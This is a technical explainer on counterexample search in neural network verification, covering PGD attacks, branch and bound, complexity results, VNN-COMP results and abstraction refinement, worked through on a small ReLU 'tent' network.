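# Falsification-first workflows: searching for counterexamples in neural network verification and training

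## What a counterexample is and why it is often cheaper than a proof

Falsification is the search for a case in which a system breaks a rule it must obey. In a falsification-first workflow, a program searches for an input that makes the system break the rule before anyone tries to prove that the system obeys it everywhere, and the result determines the next step. Engineers apply such workflows to neural networks that classify images or advise pilots, to vehicle controllers, and to network training. One failing input refutes a claim of safety, and a single run of the system confirms the failure, whereas a proof of safety has to cover every permitted input. It is harder to decide what to conclude when the search finds nothing.

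### Networks, properties and counterexamples

For verification, a neural network is a function, built from layers of nodes, that turns a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers. Each node takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant (the bias) and applies a simple non-linear function to the total. Much of the theory concerns one such function, the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. A node is active if its total is positive and inactive if its total is negative. As long as no node switches state, the output varies linearly with the input, so the graph of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces that meet at creases.

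A network with one input and two hidden nodes is enough to show most of what matters:

y(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5), for x between 0 and 1.

Up to x = 0.5, the second node contributes nothing and y = x. Beyond that point, y = x − 2(x − 0.5) = 1 − x. The graph is a tent with its peak at (0.5, 0.5).

A *property*, or specification, is a statement that the network must satisfy for every input in a stated set. For example, "y ≤ 0.4 for every x in [0, 1]" is a false property of the tent network. The input x = 0.5 is a *counterexample* because it lies in the stated set and the network violates the property there. Every other x strictly between 0.4 and 0.6 is also a counterexample, but one is enough to disprove the property. The property "y ≤ 0.6 for every x in [0, 1]" holds.

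Properties of practical interest have the same form. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLU nodes and takes five numbers that describe the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft. It scores each possible advisory, and the system picks the one with the lowest score. One property requires that the score for "clear of conflict" never exceed 1,500 when the other aircraft is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flying at 60 feet per second or less, and one's own aircraft is flying at 1,145 feet per second or more. A counterexample would be five numbers within those limits that produce a "clear of conflict" score above 1,500. For image classifiers, the usual property is local robustness, which requires that no change to a given image within a stated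 size alter its label.

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) write the general pattern in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* as F(x) > 0 for all x in a box, where F may combine a network with other functions. For the property "y ≤ 0.6" on the tent network, F(x) can be 0.6 − y(x), which is always at least 0.1.

### The three answers of a verifier

A verifier is a program that takes a network and a property and returns "holds", "violated" or "unknown". VNN-COMP, the annual competition for verifiers, uses "unsat", "sat" and "unknown" instead. The competition's files describe the counterexample, so "unsat" (unsatisfiable) means that no counterexample exists and the property holds.

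A verifier is *sound* if it answers "holds" only when the property does hold. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it always answers "holds" or "violated". Katz and colleagues proved that their algorithm, Reluplex, is both sound and complete. Many faster methods are sound but not complete. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) explains the difference in terms of the range of a network's outputs. A complete verifier can compute the exact minimum and maximum, while a sound but incomplete one computes bounds that are correct but may be loose. On the tent network, a crude method might bound the two terms separately. ReLU(x) and 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) each lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between −1 and 1. These bounds are correct but too loose to show whether y stays below 0.6, so the method has to answer "unknown".

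SobolBox, a tool in the 2026 competition, errs in the opposite direction. It samples many inputs, improves the most extreme ones by optimisation, and returns "holds" if the range of outputs it has found excludes a violation. That range may be narrower than the true one, but never wider. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the tool's developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound.

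### One run against infinitely many inputs

To check that x = 0.5 refutes "y ≤ 0.4", one computes y(0.5) = 0.5, which is greater than 0.4. The check is the same whether the point came from a careful algorithm or a lucky guess. VNN-COMP uses this kind of check when two tools disagree. The tool that reports a violation must supply an input that proves it. The organisers run that input through the network and accept the claim only if the output breaks the property. A tool gains 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one.

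Computers round their arithmetic, which complicates the check slightly. Earlier editions of the competition allowed small tolerances in the constraints. Ladner and colleagues point out that this changes the problem, because a property can hold exactly and still have a "counterexample" within the tolerance. Since 2026, the input must satisfy its constraints exactly. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but the organisers do not use that input to mark another tool's "holds" verdict as wrong. For inputs extremely close to the boundary, the verdict can still depend on the software that runs the network.

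Now take the true property, "y ≤ 0.6". Suppose someone tests a thousand points and every output is at most 0.5. These tests alone don't limit the outputs in between, because a different network could match this one at all thousand points and have a narrow spike between two of them. A proof also needs a fact about how the function behaves between the tests, and that fact has to come from the weights. In this network, the slope is never steeper than 1 in either direction. Eleven points at intervals of 0.1 are then enough, because every x lies within 0.05 of a tested point and y can be at most 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55. This approach scales badly. Eleven values for each of the five ACAS Xu inputs make 161,051 points, and a small colour image with 3,072 inputs would need 11 to the power of 3,072.

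One can instead reason by cases, according to which nodes are active. The tent has two cases, y = x and y = 1 − x, and both stay at or below 0.5. A network with n ReLU nodes has up to 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for the 300 nodes of an ACAS Xu network. Katz and colleagues report that a naive encoding runs into this explosion in practice. Reluplex avoids much of it because many nodes do not matter for the property being checked.

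### Checking is cheap by theorem, finding is not

In the worst case, finding a counterexample is hard. Katz and colleagues stated in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network has one is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly, meaning that the certificate's length and the checking time grow no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class. Nobody has a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

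The original proof by Katz and colleagues had two flaws. Sälzer and Lange addressed them in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) and gave the full repair in the expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022). In one flawed step, Katz and colleagues argued that one can guess a failing input and run the network on it, but they did not show that the input could be written without an enormous number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which linear piece of its activation function each node is on. Fixing these choices leaves a linear program, which computers can solve in polynomial time. So whenever a counterexample exists for a ReLU network, one of polynomial size exists too, and it can be checked in polynomial time.

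The other flaw lay in the proof that the problem is hard. That proof translates a logic puzzle, 3SAT, into a network. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the puzzle is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause comes out true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) equals 1 if at least one of its three terms is 1, and 0 if none is. A network that adds up m such clauses reaches the output m exactly when the assignment solves the puzzle. Network inputs can take values between 0 and 1, however, so the construction needs an extra part that rules these out. The part that Katz and colleagues used was ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε), with the requirement that it lie between 0 and a tiny ε. Sälzer and Lange noticed that x = 2ε passes this test although it is near neither 0 nor 1 on the scale of ε. They replaced it with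 ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which is zero only at 0 and 1. (A later version of Katz and colleagues' paper also mended this part, but not the missing bound on the certificate.)

Sälzer and Lange later showed that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that, for the same small networks, deciding whether "y ≤ t" holds is coNP-hard for any threshold t and any input set that contains an open region. In coNP problems, "no" answers have short certificates, as "yes" answers do in NP. Every false property of a ReLU network therefore has a short refutation, but if the two classes differ, as most theorists expect, some true properties have no short proof.

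That asymmetry concerns what one can write down and check, and it gives no fast method of search. A program that quickly found a counterexample whenever one existed would solve 3SAT quickly, so if P ≠ NP, as is commonly believed, every fast search must miss some counterexamples. Random sampling can fail even on the tent network. A random point is a counterexample to "y ≤ 0.4" with probability 0.2. For "y ≤ 0.499", the counterexamples shrink to an interval of width 0.002, and a thousand random points all miss it about 13.5% of the time. Following the slope uphill in small steps finds the tent's peak from any starting point, because there is only one. But in Sälzer and Lange's one-layer construction, the input space has a corner for each of the 2ⁿ assignments of the n variables, and the slope may lead to a corner that does not solve the puzzle.

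These results describe worst-case networks, and few trained networks encode logic puzzles. In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, a single-author technical report, Soltanalian (2026) argues that the hard cases do not disappear when a little noise is added to the weights. He constructs networks and adds random noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, about 0.0005, to every weight and bias. The gap between "holds" and "violated" in these networks grows with the number of clauses faster than the noise can close it. No sound and complete verifier then runs in polynomial expected time on all such networks, unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP quickly. He notes that the theorem does not show typical trained networks are hard to verify.

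The problem remains hard even when the network has few inputs. For networks with ℓ layers, n nodes per hidden layer and d inputs, the number of flat pieces can grow like n to the power of (ℓ − 1)d. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, prove that going through all the pieces is essentially the best possible method in the worst case, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis (that 3SAT takes exponential time). Sälzer and Lange show that the problem is solvable in polynomial time if the number of ReLU nodes stays below a fixed bound.

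So the evidence that counterexamples are often easy to find comes from the networks people test. The 2026 competition gives a rough measure of how easy. Its organisers included a deliberately simple baseline, SuperSimple, which tries a gradient-based attack, then computes bounds on the outputs, and returns no answer if neither settles the question. SuperSimple found 1,007 violations, 85% as many as the 1,182 found by the winner, alpha-beta-CROWN, but it proved only 544 properties, 27% as many as the winner's 1,982.

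The comparison is imperfect. SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor, entered 17 benchmarks while the winner entered 24, and gave 14 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The choice of problems also affects the comparison, because the CIFAR-100 image benchmark excluded cases that CROWN, the method SuperSimple tries first for proofs, could already prove. And the count of violations can include only those that some tool found. Still, the gap between 85% and 27% is wide, and it fits the usual practice of attacking first.

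### Four uses of a counterexample, and the evidence about them

A verifier that searches for counterexamples before attempting a proof stops at the first one it finds, because that counterexample disproves the property. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) verifies a simplified model that allows every behaviour of the real system and possibly more. When a counterexample to the model does not fail on the real system, CEGAR uses it to make the model more precise. Simulation-based falsification searches simulated runs of a controller for one that breaks a requirement and reports that run to the engineers. The requirement is often written in signal temporal logic, a language for properties of signals over time. Adversarial training and counterexample-guided repair train the network on failing inputs to remove the failures.

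Theorems can establish that such a loop ends, or that its "holds" verdict can be trusted, for every system that meets their assumptions, but they seldom predict how long a particular run will take. Competitions and controlled tests compare time and success on equal terms, though only for the problems that somebody selected. Simulation studies measure how often a search finds a failure and how many runs it takes, but someone must still reproduce the failure on the real vehicle to show that it happens there. When a search finds nothing, testers can sometimes use statistics to put an upper limit on the probability of failure. That limit applies only to inputs from the distribution they sampled, and an adversary can choose others. Training experiments can show that a network withstands the attacks its developers tried, but a stronger attack may still succeed. Case studies follow systems from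 a simulated failure to a physical test or a redesign, but they cover so few systems that it is hard to tell how often that happens.

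## Theory: verifiers that attack before they prove

Alpha-beta-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition, normally uses three stages to check whether F(x) > 0 for every x in a box, according to Li and colleagues. First, a gradient attack looks for an x with F(x) ≤ 0, and the verifier stops if it finds one. If it doesn't, a single pass of bound propagation computes a guaranteed lower bound on F over the whole box. A positive bound proves the property. Otherwise, the verifier uses branch and bound, splitting the problem into smaller ones, bounding each of them and attacking again inside them until it has an answer. If it runs out of time first, it returns "unknown".

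The tent network, y(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) for x between 0 and 1, is small enough that a reader can work through all of this by hand.

### The attack

The attack is usually projected gradient descent (PGD). It needs a function L that grows as an input comes closer to violating the property. For "y ≤ 0.4", L(x) = y(x) − 0.4 will do. From a starting point x₀, the attack repeats an update that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write in essentially this form:

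xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + s · sign(∇L(xₜ)) )

The gradient ∇L lists how fast L rises as each input number increases. The sign function keeps only the direction (+1, −1 or 0), so every input number with a nonzero slope moves by the full step size s. The projection Π moves the point back to the nearest allowed one, which for a box means clipping each number to its limits.

On the tent network, suppose the attack starts at x₀ = 0.1 with s = 0.2. The slope is 1, so the first step moves to x = 0.3, where y = 0.3 still satisfies "y ≤ 0.4". The next step reaches x = 0.5, where y = 0.5 refutes the property after three runs of the network.

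For "y ≤ 0.6", the same path reaches 0.5 without a violation. This point lies on the crease, where the slope is undefined. Common software treats the second node as inactive there, so the attack moves on to 0.7, finds a slope of −1 and moves back to 0.5. It alternates between the two points until it runs out of steps. No counterexample exists, but the attack's failure to find one doesn't prove that.

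With a single input, random guessing would do nearly as well as PGD. PGD does much better with many inputs because it makes their small effects add up. Suppose L is linear in 3,072 inputs, each with slope +1 or −1, and each input may move by at most ε. PGD moves all of them in the right direction and raises L by 3,072ε. At a uniformly random point, the effects mostly cancel. The change in L has a standard deviation of 32ε, and only about one point in 30,000 raises L by more than 128ε, or 4% of PGD's increase.

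Where PGD ends up depends on where it starts, so verifiers usually run it from several random points, called random restarts. If each start succeeds with probability 5%, at least one of ten independent starts succeeds about 40% of the time, and at least one of a hundred succeeds about 99.4% of the time. Li and colleagues run a large batch of starting points at once. The verifier in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025), which works out which parts of an image a classification depends on, begins with one random start and ten steps. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe a benchmark whose designers attacked each candidate image with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, and kept only the images for which every attack failed.

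### One pass of bounds

Plain interval arithmetic gives only y ≤ 1 for the tent because it bounds the two ReLU terms separately, even though both depend on the same x.

Alpha-beta-CROWN uses linear bounds, which keep that dependence. If the input z of a ReLU node lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope α between 0 and 1. If z cannot change sign, no approximation is necessary, because the node is either always active or always inactive. The verifier starts at the output and works backwards, replacing each uncertain node by its lower or upper line according to the sign of the weight in front of it. At the input it has a linear function that bounds the whole network, and it can read off the extreme value of that function from the corners of the box. Li and colleagues compare the cost of one such pass to that of computing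 a gradient.

In the tent, the first node is never negative and ReLU(x) is simply x. The second has z = x − 0.5, which runs from −0.5 to 0.5. An upper limit on y needs the lower line for this node, since the network subtracts it:

y ≤ x − 2α(x − 0.5) = α + (1 − 2α)x

With α = 0 this becomes y ≤ x, so the limit over the box is 1, no better than intervals. With α = 0.5 the x cancels and y ≤ 0.5, which is exact and immediately proves "y ≤ 0.6". Alpha-beta-CROWN searches for good slopes (the "alpha" in its name) by gradient ascent. On larger networks even the best slopes usually leave a gap, and then the verifier has to split.

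### Branch and bound

One way to split is by the state of a node. Suppose the verifier had used plain intervals and could prove only y ≤ 1. It can split on whether the second ReLU is active, which separates the tent's two straight pieces. The maximum of y on each piece is 0.5, so the property holds. In the active half, the verifier has to simplify x − 2(x − 0.5) to 1 − x before bounding it. Otherwise, plain intervals would still allow x = 1 in the first term and x = 0.5 in the second, giving y ≤ 1 again.

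The alternative is to cut the input box. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) describes a simple version that halves the box, bounds the output on each part with plain interval arithmetic, and next takes the oldest part not yet proved. On the tent network, it proves "y ≤ 0.6" after four cuts, which leave five pieces, the narrowest 0.0625 wide. With several inputs, the verifier also has to choose which one to cut. Alpha-beta-CROWN often picks the input with the largest product of box width and coefficient size in the linear bound. Cutting inputs suits control problems with only a few inputs. For images, *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* splits on ReLU nodes instead, because that works better when there are many inputs.

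### Why a failed attack cannot produce a false "holds"

A branch-and-bound verifier keeps a list of open subproblems and returns "holds" only when the list is empty. It removes a subproblem only when a bound proves the property on that part, or when it replaces the subproblem with smaller parts that together cover it. A failed attack doesn't remove any subproblems, so an attack with a badly chosen step size, or even one that always returns the same useless point, would slow the verifier down but would not make it return "holds" for a false property.

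The attack can only produce the answer "violated", and the verifier runs the network on the candidate before accepting it. This check matters for the stricter definition used by Boetius and colleagues, which also requires a sound verifier to return only genuine counterexamples. The check has to cover the exact input that the tool outputs. Agate, an early-stage tool in the 2026 competition, had a late bug in the code that processed its counterexamples, which made some of them invalid. Ladner and colleagues counted 955 answers from Agate that were wrong or lacked a counterexample. Its developer names the bug as one cause of the poor result.

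Completeness comes from branch and bound alone. Splitting on ReLU nodes produces a finite number of cases, and once a subproblem fixes the state of every node, a linear program finds the exact worst output for that subproblem. The procedure therefore ends with a correct answer even if every attack fails.

The algorithm that Boetius and colleagues present can also refute a property without any attack. It returns "violated" when the bounds show that every point in some box breaks the property. For "y ≤ 0.4" on the tent network, halving the box with plain intervals refutes the property at the fifteenth box, the interval from 0.4375 to 0.5, where y is at least 0.4375, while PGD needed three runs of the network.

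Completeness depends on how the verifier splits and bounds. Boetius and colleagues give halving with plain intervals as an example of a complete method, but in exact arithmetic it cannot prove the true property "y ≤ 0.5". However many times the verifier halves the input range, the piece that begins at x = 0.5 has an upper bound of 0.5 plus its own width, which is always above 0.5. Splitting on the ReLU proves the same property in one step.

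In practice, time limits can keep a complete verifier from reaching an answer. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* reports a test on a network with about 24,600 nodes, using ten CIFAR-10 images (small colour photographs) and a limit of 60 seconds per query. Each query tested whether the label could change if certain input features changed. For an average of 461 features per image, the verifier neither found a counterexample nor proved that none existed. It spent about two and a half hours on each image. A longer run might have settled some of these queries either way.

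PGD can help with a proof only when L has no misleading peaks or valleys. Abad Rocamora, Sahin and colleagues (2022), in *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks*, use it in both roles. Their networks multiply intermediate values instead of applying ReLU. Let g(z) be the score of the correct label minus that of a rival, so that a negative value means a wrong answer. PGD on g produces a real input, and the value of g there is an upper limit on the minimum. For a lower limit, the verifier runs PGD on a different function:

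h(z) = g(z) + k · Σ (zᵢ − lᵢ)(zᵢ − uᵢ)

Inside the box from l to u, every product in the sum is zero or negative, so h never exceeds g. If k is large enough, h is convex and PGD converges to its global minimum, which is a lower bound on g. The gap between h and g is at most k/4 times the sum of the squared widths of the box. Branching eventually closes the gap because halving every width cuts this limit to a quarter.

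### Where following the slope fails

PGD can't move from a point where L is flat, because the gradient there is zero. For example, ReLU(x − 0.9) is zero for every x up to 0.9, so PGD never moves if it starts below 0.9. Some networks are flat almost everywhere. Ladner and colleagues list a benchmark of traffic-sign classifiers that use the sign function as an activation, and the slope of that function is zero except at its jump.

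A poor choice of L can also create a flat region. For image classifiers, Mądry and colleagues maximise the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. If the correct label's score leads all the others by 120, the other labels' combined probability is around 10⁻⁵². Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds that to zero, so the computed gradient is also zero. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* uses the difference between two scores as its L, which does not saturate in this way.

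A slope can also lead to the wrong peak. Add a third node to the tent:

y(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) + 8·ReLU(x − 0.9)

The output is unchanged up to x = 0.9, then rises steeply from 0.1 to 0.8 at x = 1, so "y ≤ 0.6" is now false. With steps of 0.2, PGD from any start below 0.9 moves toward the old peak at 0.5 and stays near it. Only starts above 0.9 succeed. One random start in ten falls there, so ten restarts find the violation 65% of the time.

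Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images and ran it until the loss stopped rising. The end points lay far apart, but their losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. They conjecture that attacks using only gradients will not find much better points, but say their runs cannot exclude isolated maxima with much larger losses. Missing such a maximum may be tolerable in training, but in verification a single one is enough to make a property false.

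### Other ways to search

Splitting the input box also helps the attack. On the three-node network, an attack confined to the interval from 0.5 to 1 has a 20% chance of starting above 0.9. The chance rises to 40% on the interval from 0.75 to 1 and to 80% on the interval from 0.875 to 1. Li and colleagues attack each subdomain during branch and bound because counterexamples may be easier to find in a smaller region. The order in which the verifier visits the subdomains affects how soon it reaches one that contains a counterexample.

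In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, the attacks use more computation as the run goes on. After a short first attack, the verifier repeatedly runs a 500-step gradient method inside the tree, and it also tries points that the bound computations produce as a by-product. Successive queries differ by only one or a few input features, so if the first attack fails, the verifier runs 128 short attacks in parallel from the end point of the previous search, varying only the new features.

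Other tools start without gradients. PEREGRiNN (Khedr, Ferlez and Shoukry, 2020) samples the allowed input set uniformly and runs the network on every sample before it attempts a proof. Sampling works even where the gradient is zero, but each sample's chance of finding a counterexample equals the share of the set's volume that violates the property, and the overall chance rises with the number of samples. NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, first runs a simulation-guided search with a fixed number of samples. If that finds nothing, it computes the set of reachable outputs with a coarse approximation, then a finer one, and finally, where it can, an exact method.

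Agate instead ran its attack in parallel with branch and bound. The user waits only for whichever finishes first, but the two share a processor.

### When attacking first saves time

Let c be the mean time the attack takes per instance, q the share of instances on which it succeeds, and v the mean time the verifier would need on those same instances without it. Let w be the mean time on all the other instances. The expected time per instance is then

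- qv + (1 − q)w without the attack, and
- c + (1 − q)w with it.

Attacking first saves an average of qv − c per instance, so it saves time when q exceeds c/v. If the attack takes c = 1 second and the verifier would need v = 20 seconds, the break-even share is 5%. An attack that succeeds on q = 30% of instances saves an average of 0.3 × 20 − 1 = 5 seconds per instance, while one that succeeds on 1% adds an average of 0.8 seconds.

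The value of v should be the time branch and bound would take on the instances that the attack refutes. The verifier's average over all instances is the wrong number to use because it includes long proofs, which the attack cannot shorten. Branch and bound may also solve some of the refuted instances quickly. On others it may hit the time limit, and then the attack changes the result from "unknown" to "violated", a gain the formula does not include. VNN-COMP has awarded no bonus for speed in its last two editions, so an attack raises a tool's score only on instances where branch and bound would have timed out.

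The choice of instances can make q close to zero. On the benchmark filtered with 1,000 restarts, for example, another PGD attack would find few counterexamples. On that benchmark, verifiers need to use the attack budget for computing bounds or for a different kind of search.

The same reasoning can be used to decide when to stop restarting. Suppose 30% of instances have a counterexample that each start finds with probability one half, and a start takes 0.1 seconds. The first start saves 0.3 × 0.5 × 20 = 3 seconds on average, far more than it takes. Each failure makes it less likely that the instance has such a counterexample. After five failures the probability has fallen to 1.3%, and a sixth start still saves 0.13 seconds on average, slightly more than it takes. A seventh would save only 0.07 seconds, so it is not worth running.

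The attack should not always run first. Li and colleagues note that the stages can be arranged in different orders. Suppose the attack takes c seconds and settles a share q of the instances, while the single pass of bounds takes b seconds and proves a share p. Together, the two stages take an average of c + (1 − q)b seconds per instance if the attack runs first and b + (1 − p)c if the bounds do. The attack should run first if q/c > p/b, that is, if it settles more instances per second. For example, if the attack takes 1 second and settles 30% of instances, and the bounding pass takes 0.2 seconds and settles 10%, the average is 1.14 seconds with the attack first and 1.10 seconds with the bounds first.

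## Theory: abstraction refinement guided by counterexamples

Branch and bound leaves the network unchanged and divides the problem into smaller cases. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) instead verifies a simpler model, called an abstraction. Because the abstraction may allow more behaviours than the real system, it can violate a property that the real system satisfies. A counterexample to the abstraction is *spurious* if the real system satisfies the property on the same input.

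### The loop in model checking

The method comes from model checking, in which a program examines every state that a piece of hardware or software can reach. The number of states can grow exponentially with the number of variables, so large designs become unmanageable. *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) shrinks the problem by treating each group of states as one abstract state. The abstract model can move from group A to group B whenever at least one real state in A can move to one in B. It therefore has a matching run for every real run, along with some runs that match no real one.

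Their example is a traffic light that cycles through red, green and yellow, and the property to check is that it always eventually turns red again. Suppose the abstraction groups green and yellow together as "go". The step from green to yellow becomes a step from "go" to itself, so the abstract light can stay in "go" forever. That run violates the property, but the real light cannot behave that way, so the counterexample is spurious.

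The full loop has four steps:

1. Build an abstraction of the system.
2. Verify the property on the abstraction. If it holds there, return "holds".
3. Otherwise, test the counterexample on the real system. If it is a violation there too, return "violated".
4. If it is spurious, refine the abstraction (make it more precise) and go back to step 2.

Step 2 relies on a theorem that Clarke and colleagues state for properties about all runs of a system. If the states in each group agree on the basic facts that the property mentions, such as whether the light is red, then a property that is true of the abstraction is also true of the system. The converse fails, so a violation on the abstraction may not occur in the system, and step 3 must check it. If the counterexample is spurious, the verifier has ruled out a failure only on the run or input it tested, and the system may still fail on another.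 ARIsTEO, a tool for testing controllers, refines a surrogate model in a similar loop, but a surrogate that is not guaranteed to over-approximate the system cannot justify the answer "holds".

To refine the model, Clarke and colleagues find the shortest initial part of the abstract run that no real run matches, and split the group where that part ends. For the traffic light, this separates green from yellow. In larger systems, there are usually several ways to split a group, and the best one leaves the smallest abstract model. Clarke and colleagues prove that finding it is NP-hard, so they use a fast heuristic. They tried this on a Fujitsu circuit design with about 500 latches and 10,000 lines of code, which two other model checkers had failed to verify. The method found a subtle error after three refinements. Kurshan's earlier localization reduction also used counterexamples to refine models,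 but it either kept a variable in full or let it take any value.

### Deleting a node from the tent network

For a neural network with output y and a property "y ≤ c", an abstraction is a second network whose output y′ satisfies y(x) ≤ y′(x) for every allowed input x. If y′ never exceeds c, neither does y. The simplest way to abstract the tent, y(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5), is to delete the second node. The tent subtracts twice that node's value, which is never negative, so deleting the node never lowers the output. Between 0 and 1, the abstraction is y′ = x.

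The first property, "y ≤ 1.1", holds for the abstraction, which never exceeds 1, so it also holds for the tent. The verifier does not need to analyze the second node.

For "y ≤ 0.6", the verifier might return x = 1, where y′ = 1. The real network gives y(1) = 0, so the counterexample is spurious. Any other input above 0.6 would also have been a spurious counterexample, because the tent is at most 0.4 there. Refinement restores the second node and thus the original network, on which the verifier proves the property. This takes two verifier runs, while direct verification would have taken one.

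For the false property "y ≤ 0.4", the number of rounds can depend on which counterexample the verifier returns. Every x above 0.4 violates the property on the abstraction. If the verifier returns x = 0.45, the real output is also 0.45 and the loop ends with "violated". If it returns x = 1, the counterexample is spurious and the loop needs another round, even though a third of the range from 0.4 to 1 consists of real counterexamples.

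### Merging nodes

Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, shrink networks by merging hidden nodes. To ensure that merging can only raise the output, they first sort the nodes into types. If a node has both positive and negative outgoing weights, they replace it with two copies that have the same inputs, one keeping the positive outgoing weights and the other the negative ones. Then they work backwards from the output and split the copies again where necessary, so that raising any node's value either always raises the output or always lowers it. The new network computes the same function with at most four times as many hidden nodes.

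Two nodes in the same layer can merge if they have the same type. On each incoming connection, the merged node takes the larger of the two original weights if increasing the nodes' values increases the output, and the smaller if it decreases the output. Each outgoing weight is the sum of the two original weights.

Suppose two nodes have values v₁ and v₂, positive outgoing weights a and b, and push the output up. The merged node's value v is at least as large as both, so

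(a + b)·v ≥ a·v₁ + b·v₂

and the output cannot fall. The argument for the other types is the same with some signs reversed. It requires the incoming values to be nonnegative, because a larger weight on a negative number gives a smaller product. The outputs of ReLU nodes always meet this condition, but the network's own inputs may not. For example, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals 1 at x = −1, while the merged version, 2·ReLU(x), gives 0 there. Shifting the inputs so that they start at zero, and adjusting the biases to match, avoids the problem.

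The tent's two nodes have different types, so they cannot merge. Cohen, Elboher and colleagues (2022), in *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification*, give a small example in which merging is possible:

y(x) = 3·ReLU(10x) + 4·ReLU(x), for x between 20 and 21.

The larger incoming weight is 10 and the outgoing weights add up to 7, so the merged network is y′(x) = 7·ReLU(10x). The property "y ≤ 800" is true, since y is at most 714. But y′(20) = 1,400, whereas y(20) = 680, so x = 20 is a spurious counterexample.

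To refine the abstraction, Elboher and colleagues split one original node off from its merged group. They look for the node whose merger caused the most error at the spurious counterexample, scoring each incoming connection by multiplying its change in weight by the difference between the node's own value and the merged node's value. In their example, a merged node with value 4 at the counterexample stands for three nodes with values 1, 4 and 2. The nodes' scores are 3 × 3 = 9, 0 and 2 × 2 = 4, so they split off the first node. The counterexample may remain after this split, in which case the loop needs more splits.

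They also have to decide how many nodes to merge at the start. Merging as many as possible leaves at most four nodes in each hidden layer. A more cautious version tests a sample of inputs after every merger and stops once one violates the property on the abstraction. Elboher and colleagues expected the cautious version to do better, but in their tests merging as much as possible was almost always faster.

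### Later abstractions

In *Abstraction and Refinement*, Liu, Xing and colleagues (2022) need only two types of node, those that raise the output and those that lower it. A node that raises the output may keep both its positive weights to other such nodes and its negative weights to nodes that lower the output, because both connections raise the output. Preparing the network therefore at most doubles its size instead of quadrupling it.

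They also let the tool *freeze* a node, which means replacing it with a constant equal to its upper bound if the node pushes the output up, or its lower bound if it pushes the output down. The constant then becomes part of the next layer's biases, and the node disappears. Deleting the tent's second node amounts to freezing it at its lower bound, 0. Freezing the first node as well, at its upper bound of 1, leaves the constant y′ = 1, which is the bound that plain interval arithmetic gives. Freezing can lose less precision than merging. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the true output is 5, and merging two nodes raises it to 15, while freezing one of them raises it only to 7.

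Reversing these steps takes care because their order can affect the result. Suppose nodes P and Q feed nodes R and S with weights a (P to R), b (P to S), c (Q to R) and d (Q to S), and all four nodes push the output up. Merging R and S first, then P and Q, gives a single connection of weight max(a, b) + max(c, d). The opposite order gives max(a + c, b + d). With a = d = 1 and b = c = 0, the weights are 2 and 1. Both networks are valid abstractions, but Liu and colleagues point out that undoing steps in an arbitrary order may produce an invalid one. Their tool records the dependencies between steps and reverses a step only when no remaining step depends on it. It keeps refining until the spurious counterexample is gone.

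For convolutional networks, Ostrovsky, Barrett and Katz (2022), in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks*, instead remove a node's incoming connections and treat the node as an extra input that can take any value within computed bounds. On the tent, the second node would become a free number h between 0 and 0.5, and the output would be x − 2h. A counterexample would then give values for both x and h, such as x = 1 and h = 0, but the test on the real network would use only x. This method doesn't need to sort nodes into types, because the free number covers every value the real node could take.

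This suits convolutional networks because each node takes input from only a small patch of the previous layer. Cutting off a node can leave many earlier nodes with no route to the output, and the tool removes them all. Ostrovsky and colleagues expect it to remove very few in a fully connected network. To refine the abstraction, they restore nodes according to an importance score, such as the node's average value on test images with the same label. In this version, the spurious counterexample triggers a refinement but does not influence which nodes are restored.

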